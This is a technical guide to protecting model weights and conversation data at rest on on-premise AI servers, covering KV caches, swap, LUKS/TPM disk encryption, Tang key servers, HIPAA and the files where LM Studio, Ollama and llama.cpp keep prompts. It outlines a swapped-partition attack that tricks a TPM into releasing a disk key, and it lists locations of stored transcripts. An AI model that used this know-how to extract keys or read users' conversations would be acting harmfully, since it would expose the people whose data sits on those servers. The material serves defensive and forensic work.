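# Protecting model weights and session data at rest on local AI servers

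## What a local AI server stores and who might read it

A local AI server is a machine on an organisation's own premises that runs an AI model for its users. It does much the same job as a commercial chatbot, but the questions and documents people give it never go to a cloud provider. Serving programs, which load a model and answer requests, are easy to get. Common choices are llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio and vLLM.

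A local AI server stores the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. It also stores session data, meaning everything a conversation produces: prompts, answers, uploaded documents, logs and saved state. Running the model in-house keeps a cloud provider from reading prompts, but anyone who can access the server or obtains its disk might still be able to read the weights and session data.

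### Model weights and their files

Training a large model sets billions of numbers, which the serving program uses to produce every word. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 116.8 billion of them for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone may download. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the model's size to 60.8 GiB. In *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, Senges (2026) describes running a converted copy of 59.02 GiB on a single graphics processor (GPU) at the French security company Synacktiv.

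Most local servers keep such weights in one of two file formats, GGUF or safetensors. llama.cpp uses GGUF. ggml's *gguf.md* specifies that a GGUF file opens with a short header, followed by metadata such as the model's name and architecture, and then the weights. The format is designed to hold everything a program needs to load the model, so a thief who copies the file can load it too. Safetensors is simpler. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header, followed by a header in readable text with the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and then the raw bytes.

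The "safe" in safetensors means that loading the file cannot run hidden code, a real danger with pickle, the older Python format it replaces. Neither safetensors nor GGUF has built-in encryption, though a vendor can add its own. Anyone who copies an ordinary GGUF file can run the model, as can anyone who copies an ordinary safetensors file and the small configuration files that usually sit beside it.

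Both formats suit memory mapping, which makes a file appear as part of a program's memory. The operating system then fetches pieces of the file as the program needs them. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page explains that a program can map the numbers in a safetensors file straight from disk without making extra copies. Besides its effect on performance, memory mapping affects which data the operating system may later write back to disk.

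### One prompt, from request to answer

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft contract into the firm's internal chat page and asks for a summary. The serving program receives the request as a web message, extracts the text, puts it in a template that marks who is speaking, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each step can make another copy of the contract in memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) traced prompts through llama.cpp with a debugger and found that many of these copies remain in memory after the model has answered.

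The first way session data reaches the disk is through logs. The serving program, or the application built around it, may write requests to a file for debugging or keep a history so that the lawyer can return to the conversation next week. Defaults differ between programs. llama.cpp's server writes no separate prompt log until an operator specifies a directory for it, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page of August 2026.

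Next the model processes the tokens. For each one, it computes intermediate values that it will reuse for later tokens and stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"). Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole contract for each new word of the summary. In Senges's simplified arithmetic, the work grows with the square of the conversation's length without a cache, and in proportion to the length with one.

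The KV cache normally sits in GPU memory, but by default llama.cpp's server moves idle conversations into a second cache in ordinary memory, limited to 8 GiB, so that returning users don't have to wait. An operator can also let the server save a conversation's KV cache to a file and reload it later. Debian lists this option as off by default. When it is on, the saved files are a second way for conversation data to reach the disk.

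The third way is swap, which can put conversations on disk without anyone deciding to store them. Swap is disk space where the operating system moves memory contents when memory runs short. Linux manages memory in small, fixed-size blocks called pages. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* separates the page cache, which mirrors files, from anonymous memory, which has no file behind it. The kernel can drop a page that only repeats what a file already holds, because it can read the file again later. It has to write anonymous pages, which hold a program's working memory, to swap before reusing the space.

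The consequence for an AI server is lopsided. llama.cpp maps its weights from the file by default, so under memory pressure the kernel can simply drop those pages. The lawyer's contract sits in anonymous memory, both as text and as part of the 8 GiB cache. Memory pressure therefore pushes conversations onto the disk and leaves the weights where they already were. (A program that decrypts an encrypted weight file into its working memory loses this advantage, because the decrypted numbers no longer match any file.)

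A crash is a fourth way for session data to reach the disk. Linux can respond to a crash by writing a core dump, which *core(5)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual defines as a file containing an image of the process's memory when it terminated. On systems that use systemd's crash handler, these files go by default to a directory under /var/lib and stay for a few days. They can contain whatever the program had in memory when it crashed, including the contract.

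Backups create more copies of this data. A nightly job that copies the log directory keeps yesterday's log even if the operator deletes the original this morning. A job that images the whole disk can also copy swap and core dumps.

The summary goes back to the lawyer through the same system and may also leave copies. Chat interfaces commonly resend the earlier conversation with each new question, so a follow-up about clause 12 can send the entire contract through the server again.

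### How large a conversation becomes

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design:

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

A layer is one stage of the model's computation. In each layer, a key-value head stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, hence the 2 at the front. The head size is the length of each list. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gives 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 64. llama.cpp stores each number in 2 bytes unless told otherwise. One token therefore takes

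2 × 36 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 73,728 bytes,

or about 74 kB. The model has 64 query heads, which do the looking-up, and they share the 8 key-value heads in groups. If each had its own, the figure would be eight times higher.

By this calculation, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes about 0.7 GiB. The cache for a conversation that fills the model's limit of 131,072 tokens takes 9 GiB, a little under a sixth of the 59 GiB of weights. Senges's server reserves room for four users at 126,000 tokens each, which requires nearly 35 GiB of cache in total.

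These figures are upper limits. Half the layers in gpt-oss-120b attend to only the last 128 tokens, so a program can discard their older entries and save up to half the space. llama.cpp's server uses a reduced cache for such layers by default. Senges was unsure whether this worked reliably with prompt caching and turned it off, so the full 74 kB applies to that setup.

Size is a poor guide to sensitivity. The same 10,000 tokens logged as plain English text take about 40 kB, small enough to attach to an email, and anyone can read them. The saved cache is thousands of times bigger and contains no readable sentences, but this gives little protection because someone who loads it into the same model can ask the model to continue the conversation. In many organisations, the 59 GiB of weights are the least secret data on the machine, although their size makes them the hardest to steal.

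### Five readers

Data is at rest when it sits on storage that survives a power cut, and in use while a program works on it in memory. Disk encryption, which scrambles a whole drive or partition, protects data at rest. Whether that helps depends on who is trying to read the data.

A thief may take the server, a single drive or a backup disk. Someone could also read the data on a drive that is returned to the manufacturer for repair or sent to a recycler.

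Operating systems grant access to files largely by account, so another program running under the same account as the serving program, such as a code-editor plugin, can usually open the same files without any theft. Ibrahim and colleagues include such programs in their threat model because desktop machines routinely run them side by side. Another user of the service has less access, since they have a valid login but can make only the requests that the server accepts. An administrator has the most access and can read any file and inspect the memory of any running program.

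The last reader is an outsider on the network with no login. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Strangers can send requests to whatever such a server offers, though this doesn't mean they can read old prompts. llama.cpp's server requires no key unless the operator sets one. By default it also accepts connections only from its own machine, so on most of those 1,221 servers a person or an installation script probably changed a setting.

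The table shows what each reader can get if the disk is unencrypted. A "no" is correct only if the software has no flaw that gives the reader another way to get the data.

| Data | Thief | Program under the same account | Another user of the service | Administrator | Outsider on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Logs and histories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
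| Saved conversation state | Yes | Yes | Yes, in llama.cpp as Ibrahim and colleagues tested it | Yes | Possibly, if the server asks for no key |
| Swap | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Core dumps | Yes | Often | No | Yes | No |
| Backups | Yes, with the backup disk | Depends on file permissions | No | Yes | No |
| Prompts still in memory | Rarely | Often | No | Yes | No |

Disk encryption changes only the first of the five columns. A thief who has an encrypted drive but not the key cannot read its contents. But a backup program reads files in decrypted form, so the backup disk needs its own encryption. And if the server unlocks its disk at startup with nobody present, a thief who takes the whole machine can at least boot it.

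Encryption doesn't change the other columns because the operating system decrypts files for any program whose account has permission to read them. A person or a chip supplies the key when the server starts, and the system keeps it in memory. When a program asks for a file, the system checks the account's permission as it would without encryption, then fetches the encrypted blocks and returns their decrypted contents. The editor plugin and an administrator therefore both receive the log as the serving program wrote it. A remote user never accesses the disk directly, but the serving program reads the decrypted data on that user's behalf.

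Stopping those readers requires other measures. Separate accounts keep unrelated programs away from the files. The serving program has to check that a saved conversation belongs to the user requesting it, and network rules can keep outsiders from connecting. The administrator is harder to keep out while the model runs. Only a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted and shielded from the machine's administrator, is designed to do that.

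### Which weights need secrecy

Encrypting model weights and restricting access to them is sound practice for some weights but pointless for others. Advice on protecting AI systems often treats all weights as valuable. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for example, calls them core intellectual property and recommends encrypting them at rest and in transit and allowing only authorised staff to access them.

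gpt-oss-120b comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a thief who wants it can download it. Encrypting the file to keep it secret achieves nothing. The operator still has reason to care whether someone has altered it, a risk that RAND raises alongside theft. One check is to compute the file's SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and compare it with a trusted value. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with every model file before each round of experiments.

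The owner of proprietary weights makes money from being the only one who has them, and a leak is permanent. OpenAI points out that it cannot revoke access to a model once it has released it openly, and a company whose weights are stolen can't revoke access either. When a vendor installs a proprietary model on a customer's server, the person it wants to keep from reading the weights may well be the customer's own administrator. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this if the customer holds the key.

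A server may also hold public models that an organisation has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own records. A model can memorise passages from its training examples, so someone who prompts a fine-tuned model cleverly may be able to extract pieces of patient files or client letters. These weights deserve the same care as the records. They are also easy to overlook, because fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a comparatively small file that the server loads on top of the public weights, and anyone taking inventory by looking for one 59 GiB file will miss it.

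It is sensible to treat all session data as sensitive, because people use local servers for material they would not send to a cloud provider. Weights sit in a few known files, whereas new session data arrives with every request and can spread to any of the places in the table. Unlike the weights, old logs are not needed to answer new requests, so an operator can delete them or never write them at all.

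## Disk encryption on a server that must restart unattended

Disk encryption protects a stolen disk only if the thief cannot also get the key. A laptop's owner can type a passphrase at startup, but a server may restart after a power cut when nobody is there to type one. The model and its chat page then stay offline until someone or something supplies the key. Many operators therefore let the server obtain its own key, but anyone with access to the machine can then try to attack the mechanism that obtains it.

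### How Linux encrypts a disk

Linux encrypts disks using dm-crypt and LUKS. dm-crypt is the part of the kernel that encrypts data when it is written to the drive and decrypts it when it is read, one small block (a sector) at a time. Thomas-Krenn's *Dm-crypt Performance* explains that dm-crypt works independently of applications and file systems. A serving program therefore needs no changes. LUKS (Linux Unified Key Setup) is a format for the header at the start of an encrypted partition. The header holds what the system needs to unlock the rest of the partition.

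The key that encrypts the sectors is a long random number called the volume key. Nobody types it. The header contains one or more keyslots, and each keyslot holds the volume key in encrypted form under a different secret. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes a typical header in LUKS2, the current version. A function called Argon2id, slow by design to hinder guessing, turns the passphrase into a key that unlocks the keyslot:

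passphrase → Argon2id → keyslot key → volume key → sectors

The header also stores a hash of the volume key, so the system can check whether the passphrase was right.

A disk can have several keyslots, each of which can unlock it. An operator might use one keyslot with a chip for everyday restarts and another with a long passphrase kept in a safe. Changing a passphrase takes seconds because only the keyslot is rewritten, not the disk's sectors. But the volume key stays the same, so a new passphrase doesn't protect against someone who has already copied that key.

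LUKS2 normally encrypts sectors with AES-XTS, a mode that adds no bytes to the data, so there is no room for a checksum. A thief can't read the disk, but someone might be able to alter it without being detected. LUKS can add an integrity check, which takes up 16 or 32 bytes per sector and slows the disk somewhat. The check is mainly useful where an attacker could take a drive and bring it back.

### Letting a chip hold the key

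On most current Linux systems, a file named crypttab lists the encrypted disks and how to unlock them. ManKier's *crypttab*, a copy of the manual page from version 261 of the system manager systemd, gives six sources for the key: a typed passphrase, a file, another service on the machine, a smartcard or similar token, a FIDO2 security key, or a TPM. A key file on an unencrypted part of the same disk protects nothing. Keeping the key on a USB stick left in the server isn't much better, because anyone who steals the server also gets the stick.

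A TPM is a security chip that can release a disk key only if the machine has started in an expected state. It judges that state through a process called measured boot, which Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, describes for the Linux distribution openSUSE. Each stage of startup computes a hash of the next stage before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The chip combines it with the value already in one of its registers, known as platform configuration registers or PCRs:

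new PCR value = SHA-256(old PCR value, hash of next stage)

Software can only extend a PCR with new measurements and cannot write a chosen value into it, so the final value depends on everything measured and on the order. If someone replaces the kernel or adds an option that opens an administrator's shell, the value changes.

During set-up, systemd generates a random key for one of the LUKS keyslots. The TPM encrypts this key with another key that never leaves the chip, and ties its decryption to the current values of selected PCRs. systemd saves the encrypted key in the LUKS header. At the next start, the TPM decrypts it only if those PCRs hold the same values. systemd can also accept a list of approved values, so that an update doesn't lock the machine. A stolen drive stays locked in another computer because no other TPM can decrypt its key.

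If a thief steals the whole server and plugs it in, the TPM releases the disk key because the startup software is unchanged. The server then boots to a login prompt with its disk unlocked. The thief can take as long as they like to look for a flaw in the network services or a way to read the memory.

### Why the chip released the key to an impostor

In January 2025 the security researcher oddlama published an attack that gets past the login prompt as well. According to the opening of the post, reproduced in inks' *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (2025), the attack takes ten minutes of physical access with some preparation. oddlama demonstrated it on two real systems, one running Fedora with the automatic unlocking program Clevis and the other running NixOS with systemd's own tool.

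The weakness is in the handover between two stages of startup. A Linux machine first loads a small temporary system, the initrd, from an unencrypted part of the disk. The initrd finds the encrypted partition by an identifier, gets the key from the TPM, unlocks the partition and passes control to the full system inside it. Measured boot covers startup up to and including the initrd. In the set-ups that oddlama attacked, nothing checked that the partition was the right one.

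In the attack Planas describes, the attacker replaces the encrypted partition with one that has the same identifier, which is public, but is encrypted with the attacker's own passphrase. The server starts with its genuine firmware, kernel and initrd, so every measurement matches and the TPM releases the real key. That key doesn't unlock the false partition, so the initrd prompts for a passphrase, and the attacker enters their own. The machine now runs the attacker's system while the PCRs still hold the approved values, so a program in that system can get the real disk key from the TPM.

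The TPM worked as configured. Its policy covered the software that started the machine, but the attacker had changed only the disk that the software opened.

Trail of Bits found a related problem in confidential virtual machines, which run on hardware meant to protect them from their host. Version 2.8.0 of the standard LUKS tool accepted disk headers specifying a "null" cipher, which leaves data unencrypted, and someone who could alter the disk could supply such a header. In both cases, the system trusted metadata stored on the disk.

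Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM, Clevis, dracut and systemd* (2023) reports an earlier failure of automatic unlocking on Linux, in which a flaw in early startup gave an attacker full control of an Ubuntu 20.04 machine with a TPM-protected disk. On Windows, according to Planas, BitLocker did not encrypt the traffic between the processor and the TPM, so attackers with the right equipment could read the key off the wires. Neodyme, a German security firm, reports that the BitLocker configuration it sees most often at companies unlocks the disk automatically.

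An attack of this kind requires a restart and physical access to the machine, which limits who can carry it out. It is unlikely in a guarded data centre, but many local AI servers sit in an office cupboard or under a desk, where a cleaner or visiting technician could easily have ten minutes alone with them. A short outage at night also looks much like a power cut.

### Fixes in IncusOS, systemd and the distributions

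IncusOS, a Linux system built to run virtual machines and containers, shows how hard the problem is to recognise. In the forum thread *Potential LUKS encryption bypass through filesystem confusion*, a user asked whether oddlama's attack applied to it. The developers first thought it did not, because IncusOS keeps its programs on a separate, signed, read-only partition and forbids running programs from the partition that an attacker could replace. They later found that IncusOS was vulnerable.

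The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-32606 Detail*, published in March 2026, describes an attack on IncusOS in which the attacker's partition only needed to contain a systemd unit, a configuration file that tells the system what to run at startup. The attacker could then steal the volume key, read or alter the real disk, and put everything back without leaving a trace. IncusOS warned its users that this worked even on a machine that was fully shut down.

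The update fixes the vulnerability, but anyone who already has the volume key can still open the disk. The National Vulnerability Database therefore advises anyone who suspects an attacker had physical access to wipe the machine and reinstall, because that is the only way to replace the volume key on IncusOS.

IncusOS now uses PCR 15, one of the TPM's registers. As Planas explains, this remedy measures the disk's identity as well as the software. PCR 15 starts at zero, and the policy requires it to be zero when the TPM releases the key. As soon as the initrd opens any disk, it extends PCR 15 with a value derived from that disk's volume key. If the initrd opens an attacker's false partition, PCR 15 changes before the false system starts, and the TPM no longer releases the real key.

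systemd has supported this measurement since version 253, but the manual for version 261 still lists it as off by default. A user writing as errorteapot (2026), in *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, asked Fedora to turn it on and pointed out a trap. An operator can include PCR 15 in the policy without any warning that nothing is measuring the disk. The register then stays at zero throughout, and the extra condition does nothing. The Fedora volunteer who replied preferred to leave the change to systemd, fearing that a different default would break other things, and thought Fedora's default set-ups safe in practice given what the attack requires.

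Lennart Poettering, who leads systemd, wrote in *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?* (2025) that PCR 15 was meant to identify the local system so that other secrets could be tied to it later. Disk encryption was supposed to fill the register, not depend on it. The design also assumed a single encrypted file system, but a server may have separate encrypted partitions for the system, the models and swap. Planas notes that three disks can produce six different values of PCR 15, depending on the order in which the initrd opens them.

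systemd 260 introduced a more direct check. Poettering, posting as pid_eins (2026), announced an option called fixate-volume-key in March 2026. The operator records a hash of the volume key in advance, and systemd won't open a disk whose key has a different hash, even if someone types a valid passphrase for it. The recorded hash has to sit in a part of the startup software that is signed or measured, or an attacker could simply edit it.

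openSUSE chose to stop the startup altogether. Its tool predicts the correct value of PCR 15, and a service in the initrd can halt the machine if the actual value differs. This avoids a drawback that Planas found in simply invalidating the policy after startup: openSUSE's update process needs access to a secret under the same policy, so every kernel update would prompt someone for a recovery PIN. Halting has its own cost. A participant in the mailing-list thread *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key* objected that it locks ordinary users out of a machine they need to repair, and would rather prevent only the automatic unlocking. On a server without a remote console, a false alarm means a trip to the building.

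These measures stop an attacker who swaps a disk, but one who can tamper with the circuit board may still get through. In one scenario from the systemd thread, the attacker blocks messages to the TPM so that the new measurement never arrives. Poettering confirmed there that systemd does not encrypt the measurements. By default, systemd makes no measurements after the kernel starts unless the machine boots through its own startup component, systemd-stub, according to its documentation. An operator who sets up the protection should check that PCR 15 changes.

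### PINs, key servers and remote consoles

Adding a PIN to the TPM's policy is a simpler defense against the swapped disk, because the attacker's system can reproduce every measurement but doesn't have the PIN. Planas notes that a PIN also protects against reading the key off the wires. However, someone has to enter it after each restart.

An administrator can unlock the disk remotely. Most rack servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that gives access to the server's screen and keyboard over the network. The administrator can also put a minimal SSH server in the initrd and log in from home. With either method, the server waits until the administrator is available. If the administrator types an ordinary LUKS passphrase with no TPM involved, an intruder could have replaced the unencrypted initrd with one that records it. Entering a TPM PIN through the remote console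 is safer, because a modified initrd changes the measurements and the PIN alone doesn't open the disk.

A key server on the local network restores unattended restarts. Clevis can work with a small program called Tang, which runs on a second machine. Tang never stores or sees the disk key. It has a secret number *s* and publishes *S = sG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. (Multiplying a point by a number is easy, and recovering the number from the result is infeasible.) During set-up, the AI server picks a random number *c*, computes *C = cG* and *K = cS*, uses *K* to protect the disk key, then discards *c* and *K* and keeps *C*. At each start it picks a new random number *e* and does the following:

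1. The AI server sends *X = C + eG* to Tang.
2. Tang returns *Y = sX*.
3. The AI server computes *K = Y − eS*.

This works because *sX* equals *sC + seG*, which is *K + eS*. The random *e* disguises the request, which keeps *K* hidden from Tang and from anyone listening on the network.

An AI server stolen from the building can't reach Tang, so its disk stays locked. But Tang doesn't authenticate clients, so someone inside the building who has the disk can connect it to any computer on the same network and unlock it there. Clevis can prevent this by requiring both a TPM and a Tang server. The swapped-disk attack would still work on the premises, because the attacker's system runs on the original machine and network. The volume check protects against this tampering, so a server at risk of both theft and on-site tampering needs it as well as Tang.

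| Method | Restarts with nobody present | Stops a swapped disk | Protects a stolen server | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM alone | Yes | No | Only up to the login prompt | A few minutes of access may be enough |
| TPM with a check of the volume | Yes | Yes, barring hardware tampering | Only up to the login prompt | Off by default and easy to set up wrongly |
| TPM with PIN | No | Yes | Yes | The service waits for a person |
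| Tang alone | Yes, if Tang is running | No | Yes, once off the network | A second machine to secure and keep running |
| Passphrase over a remote console | No | Yes | Yes | A modified initrd could record the passphrase |

After a power cut, the Tang server must start before the AI server. If the Tang server's own disk needs a key from the AI server, neither will start. Two Tang servers in different rooms avoid most such problems. For a small office with one server and no night-time users, a PIN entered over a remote console is probably better, since the drawback is that the chat service stays down overnight until someone is awake to enter the PIN.

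### Storing keys, encrypting backups and trusting drives

Large organisations often keep keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with a key without revealing it. With disk encryption, an HSM can protect the volume key only until the disk is unlocked. In the smartcard method that ManKier describes, the token uses its private key to decrypt the volume key, which then goes to the server. An administrator of the running server can extract the volume key from memory.

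Replacing a passphrase or enrolling a new TPM changes a keyslot and is quick enough to do whenever an administrator leaves. Replacing the volume key requires either reinstalling or re-encrypting every sector, which Linux tools can do in place on LUKS2. This makes sense after a suspected theft of that key but is rarely worth the trouble otherwise. The swap key is easy to rotate because Linux can generate a new random one at every start.

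If the LUKS header is damaged and there is no copy, the volume key is lost and the data on the disk can't be decrypted. A careful operator therefore keeps a copy of the header and a recovery passphrase away from the server. The passphrase is needed more often than one might expect, because replacing a broken mainboard also replaces the TPM, and a firmware update can change the TPM's measurements. The header copy also needs protection, because it contains the old keyslots and anyone who has it can use a passphrase that the operator has since revoked.

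Since disk encryption doesn't carry over to backups, the backup program should encrypt them before they leave the server, with a key stored somewhere other than the backup disk. RAND recommends backing up model weights regularly to secure locations. The program can skip public weights, but it should include any fine-tuned adapters.

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with a key inside its own controller, without using the server's processor, and unlocks when it receives the right password. The buyer has to trust firmware that outsiders can rarely inspect. In 2018 Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University reverse-engineered the firmware of several popular Crucial and Samsung solid-state drives. On some of them, the encryption key did not depend on the password. The firmware only compared the password with a stored value, and the researchers could modify that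 check and read the data. At the time, BitLocker used the drive's own encryption by default where available, so some Windows users unknowingly had no working encryption. Microsoft later changed the default to software encryption.

Those were consumer drives of an earlier generation, and the findings don't prove that a current certified server drive is flawed. Even so, dm-crypt is the safer choice where the processor can keep up, because anyone can examine its code and it works the same on every drive. A self-encrypting drive can be useful underneath it, since erasing the drive's internal key is a quick way to make the old contents unreadable.

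### The cost in speed and loading time

Cloudflare's *Speeding up Linux disk encryption* (2020) observed that many companies left their disks unencrypted because they worried about speed. It reported making the Linux encryption code at least twice as fast on Cloudflare's own servers. Much of the gain came from skipping internal queues. Linux has included a version of this change since kernel 5.9, according to Thomas-Krenn, but an operator has to turn it on with two options in crypttab.

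Measurements since then disagree widely. In an engineer's test published by Red Hat, four fast solid-state drives read in parallel at 12.2 GiB per second both with and without dm-crypt, which used about a tenth of the processor's time. *Impact of disk encryption* (2023), from the German open-source cloud project Sovereign Cloud Stack, found much larger losses, up to 43% for random writes and 26% for random reads. On one of its test machines, three encrypted drives were enough to occupy the processor completely. The report still concluded that encryption is usually safe to turn on for spinning hard disks.

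The Eclectic Light Company's *Encryption and checking hashes slows faster SSDs* (2025) covers Macs, which many people use to run local models. In its earlier tests, software encryption reduced the write speed of one of three external drives from 2.2 to 1.8 GB per second but did not change the speed of the fastest. It did slow newer, faster drives.

The results disagree partly because the tests used different workloads. Red Hat's engineer read in large blocks with 56 jobs running at once, which suits dm-crypt well. It handles small random requests less well because each one carries a fixed overhead. Loading a model is more like the large-block test, since the program reads one very large file roughly from beginning to end.

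None of these tests timed a model loading, but we can estimate the time from their results. At 12.2 GiB per second, the 59 GiB file that Senges uses would load in about 5 seconds, encrypted or not. Few programs read that fast. In a companion test on the same kind of set-up, Red Hat's engineer read through an ordinary file system and got only 3,672 MiB per second without encryption. At that speed, the file would load in about 16 seconds. If encryption cut the speed by 26%, the worst loss that Sovereign Cloud Stack found for random reads, loading would take about 22 seconds.

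The server spends those 6 seconds when it loads the model, then answers from memory, unless memory is so short that the kernel drops parts of the mapped weights and has to read and decrypt them again. Logs are too small for encryption to slow the server noticeably. A saved KV cache of 0.7 GiB takes well under a second to write on drives like those in Red Hat's test. Operators who offer saved conversations to many users should measure that load on their own hardware, but for most local AI servers speed is a poor reason to leave the disk unencrypted.

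### Government guidance and US health law

The main official guidance on this subject is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the US National Security Agency with six partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run third-party AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends encrypting model weights, outputs and logs at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). For archived copies of a model, it recommends storing the keys separately from the encrypted files, so that a thief can't get both from one location.

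Some of the guidance increases the amount of session data. It recommends logging inputs, outputs and intermediate states so that administrators can detect attacks, and using backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for log data. Both are reasonable defences against an intruder who wants to cover their tracks. On a law firm's AI server, they would produce a permanent archive of client questions, which the firm would need to encrypt and decide how long to keep. The guidance allows for this, since the agencies expect organisations to adapt it to their own risks.

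The NSA (2025) and most of the same partners followed with a sheet on data security in May 2025. It names AES-256 as the encryption standard and recommends storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. It also advises giving a model's output the same classification as its input, so a local server's summary of a confidential contract should be treated as being as confidential as the contract. Neither document addresses the disk-swapping attack that IncusOS and systemd had to deal with, so an operator could follow both, seal the key in a TPM and still be vulnerable to it.

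In US health care, encryption at rest also has a legal benefit. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals, insurers and their contractors must notify patients and the Department of Health and Human Services when "unsecured" health information leaks. Properly encrypted information doesn't count as unsecured, provided the key hasn't leaked too. A clinic that loses an encrypted drive from its AI server can avoid the notifications, even if the drive held thousands of prompts about patients.

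The condition about the key matters for unattended servers. The department's guidance advises keeping decryption tools on a separate device or at a separate location from the data. A clinic that loses a single drive but still has the server with its TPM easily meets the condition. A clinic that loses the entire server would have a much weaker argument that it meets the condition if the TPM unlocks the disk for whoever switches it on. Its argument would be strong if unlocking also required a PIN or a Tang server. The exemption does not cover an intruder who reads the logs through a running system.

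HIPAA's current Security Rule treats encryption at rest as "addressable", so an organisation must either encrypt or document why encryption isn't reasonable and adopt a reasonable equivalent if one exists. A proposal published on 6 January 2025 would remove that choice (Medcurity, *HIPAA Security Rule 2026 Update*), and it drew nearly 5,000 comments (Fierce Healthcare, *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*).

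Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has since moved the projected date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed its status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". On that timetable the rule is still a proposal at the end of 2026, and the department could still change or drop it. The existing rule remains fully enforceable, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, so a clinic that leaves its AI server's disk unencrypted already needs a written justification.

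## Conversation records left by LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp

Once a server has unlocked its disk, saved conversations are ordinary files that any program with the right permissions can open. The number of files depends mostly on the software. LM Studio saves a transcript of each chat because users expect to return to earlier conversations, while llama.cpp may save nothing. Forensic researchers have listed these files to help investigators find evidence. An administrator can use the same lists to decide what to protect and what to delete.

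### Ten prompts in three programs

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on Windows 11 and Ubuntu 24.04, running each program in a clean virtual machine. Murtuza copied the machine's whole disk before installing the program and again after using it, to identify the files the program had added. A fixed script supplied ten prompts, including requests for code, everyday questions such as how to make a cake, and invented keywords that would be easy to search for. Murtuza then shut the machine down normally and searched the disk.

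Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their answers from LM Studio on both operating systems, along with the times and the name of the model. LM Studio had stored them in human-readable JSON files, one per conversation.

Murtuza recovered all the prompts typed into Ollama's command-line tool but none of the answers. The tool keeps a history file of what the user types. This file does not include prompts sent through Ollama's API, the interface that other programs use to send requests.

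Murtuza recovered llama.cpp prompts on both systems when the user had included them in the command that starts the program, because the shell saves that command in its history. Murtuza recovered no prompts from interactive mode, in which the user starts llama.cpp first and then types prompts into it. The search for llama.cpp covered the shell history, so this result does not rule out fragments in swap.

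This small test covered only single-user workstations and one version of each program. But the results follow from how the programs work, so more prompts would probably not have changed them much.

### Copies outside the chat history

Deleting LM Studio's transcripts may leave much of their content on the disk. When a user attaches a document, LM Studio can extract its text, split it into chunks and search them for passages relevant to each question. Murtuza lists separate directories for the uploaded file, the extracted text and the searchable chunks. The disk could therefore hold three copies of the lawyer's contract, in addition to any passages quoted in the transcript, and deleting the original from the lawyer's own folder removes none of them.

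LM Studio also keeps a history of API requests, including those from scripts that never appear in its chat window. On a shared server this may be the largest record, because users and their programs normally connect through the API. Murtuza reports that a single file in this history can exceed 500 MB under heavy use. A 10,000-token conversation takes about 40 kB as plain text, so 500 MB could hold about 12,500 of them. The real number may be lower because the files are binary and probably hold other data too.

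Server logs and credentials are easier to overlook than saved chats. LM Studio's server logs record which computers connected and when. Its credentials directory can contain access tokens that a thief could use to get into outside services such as Hugging Face.

*LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) studied Ollama, LM Studio and four other local AI programs on Windows, and found that Ollama's server log normally records each request's type, time and duration, whether it succeeded, and the caller's network address. According to Murtuza, the log may also contain the full text of prompts and answers if an operator turns on debugging. An administrator who turns it on to investigate a fault and forgets to turn it off could leave a week of client questions in the log.

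Jeong and colleagues also explain that Ollama itself keeps so little because the chat application stores the conversation and resends it with each new question. In an office where staff use Chatbox, a desktop chat application, to reach an Ollama server, the transcripts are therefore on the staff's laptops. Encrypting the server's disk doesn't protect those transcripts, so the laptops need disk encryption too.

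Web front ends usually keep conversations on the server instead, often in an SQLite database. When someone deletes a chat, SQLite may only mark its space as free, and the old text can remain until new data replaces it. Recent changes can also be in a separate file ending in -wal ("write-ahead log") or -journal, which SQLite uses to recover from a crash. An administrator who copies or deletes only the main database file can miss those changes.

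The table gives the main locations, mostly from Murtuza. The sign ~ stands for the home directory of the account that runs the program.

| Program | Record | Location |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | Chat transcripts | `~/.lmstudio/conversations/` |
| LM Studio | Uploaded files | `~/.lmstudio/user-files/` |
| LM Studio | Text extracted from documents | `~/.lmstudio/.internal/parsed-documents-cache/` |
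| LM Studio | Searchable document chunks | `~/.lmstudio/.internal/cached-rag-pipeline-chunks/` |
| LM Studio | API request history | `~/.lmstudio/.internal/api-prediction-history/packs/` |
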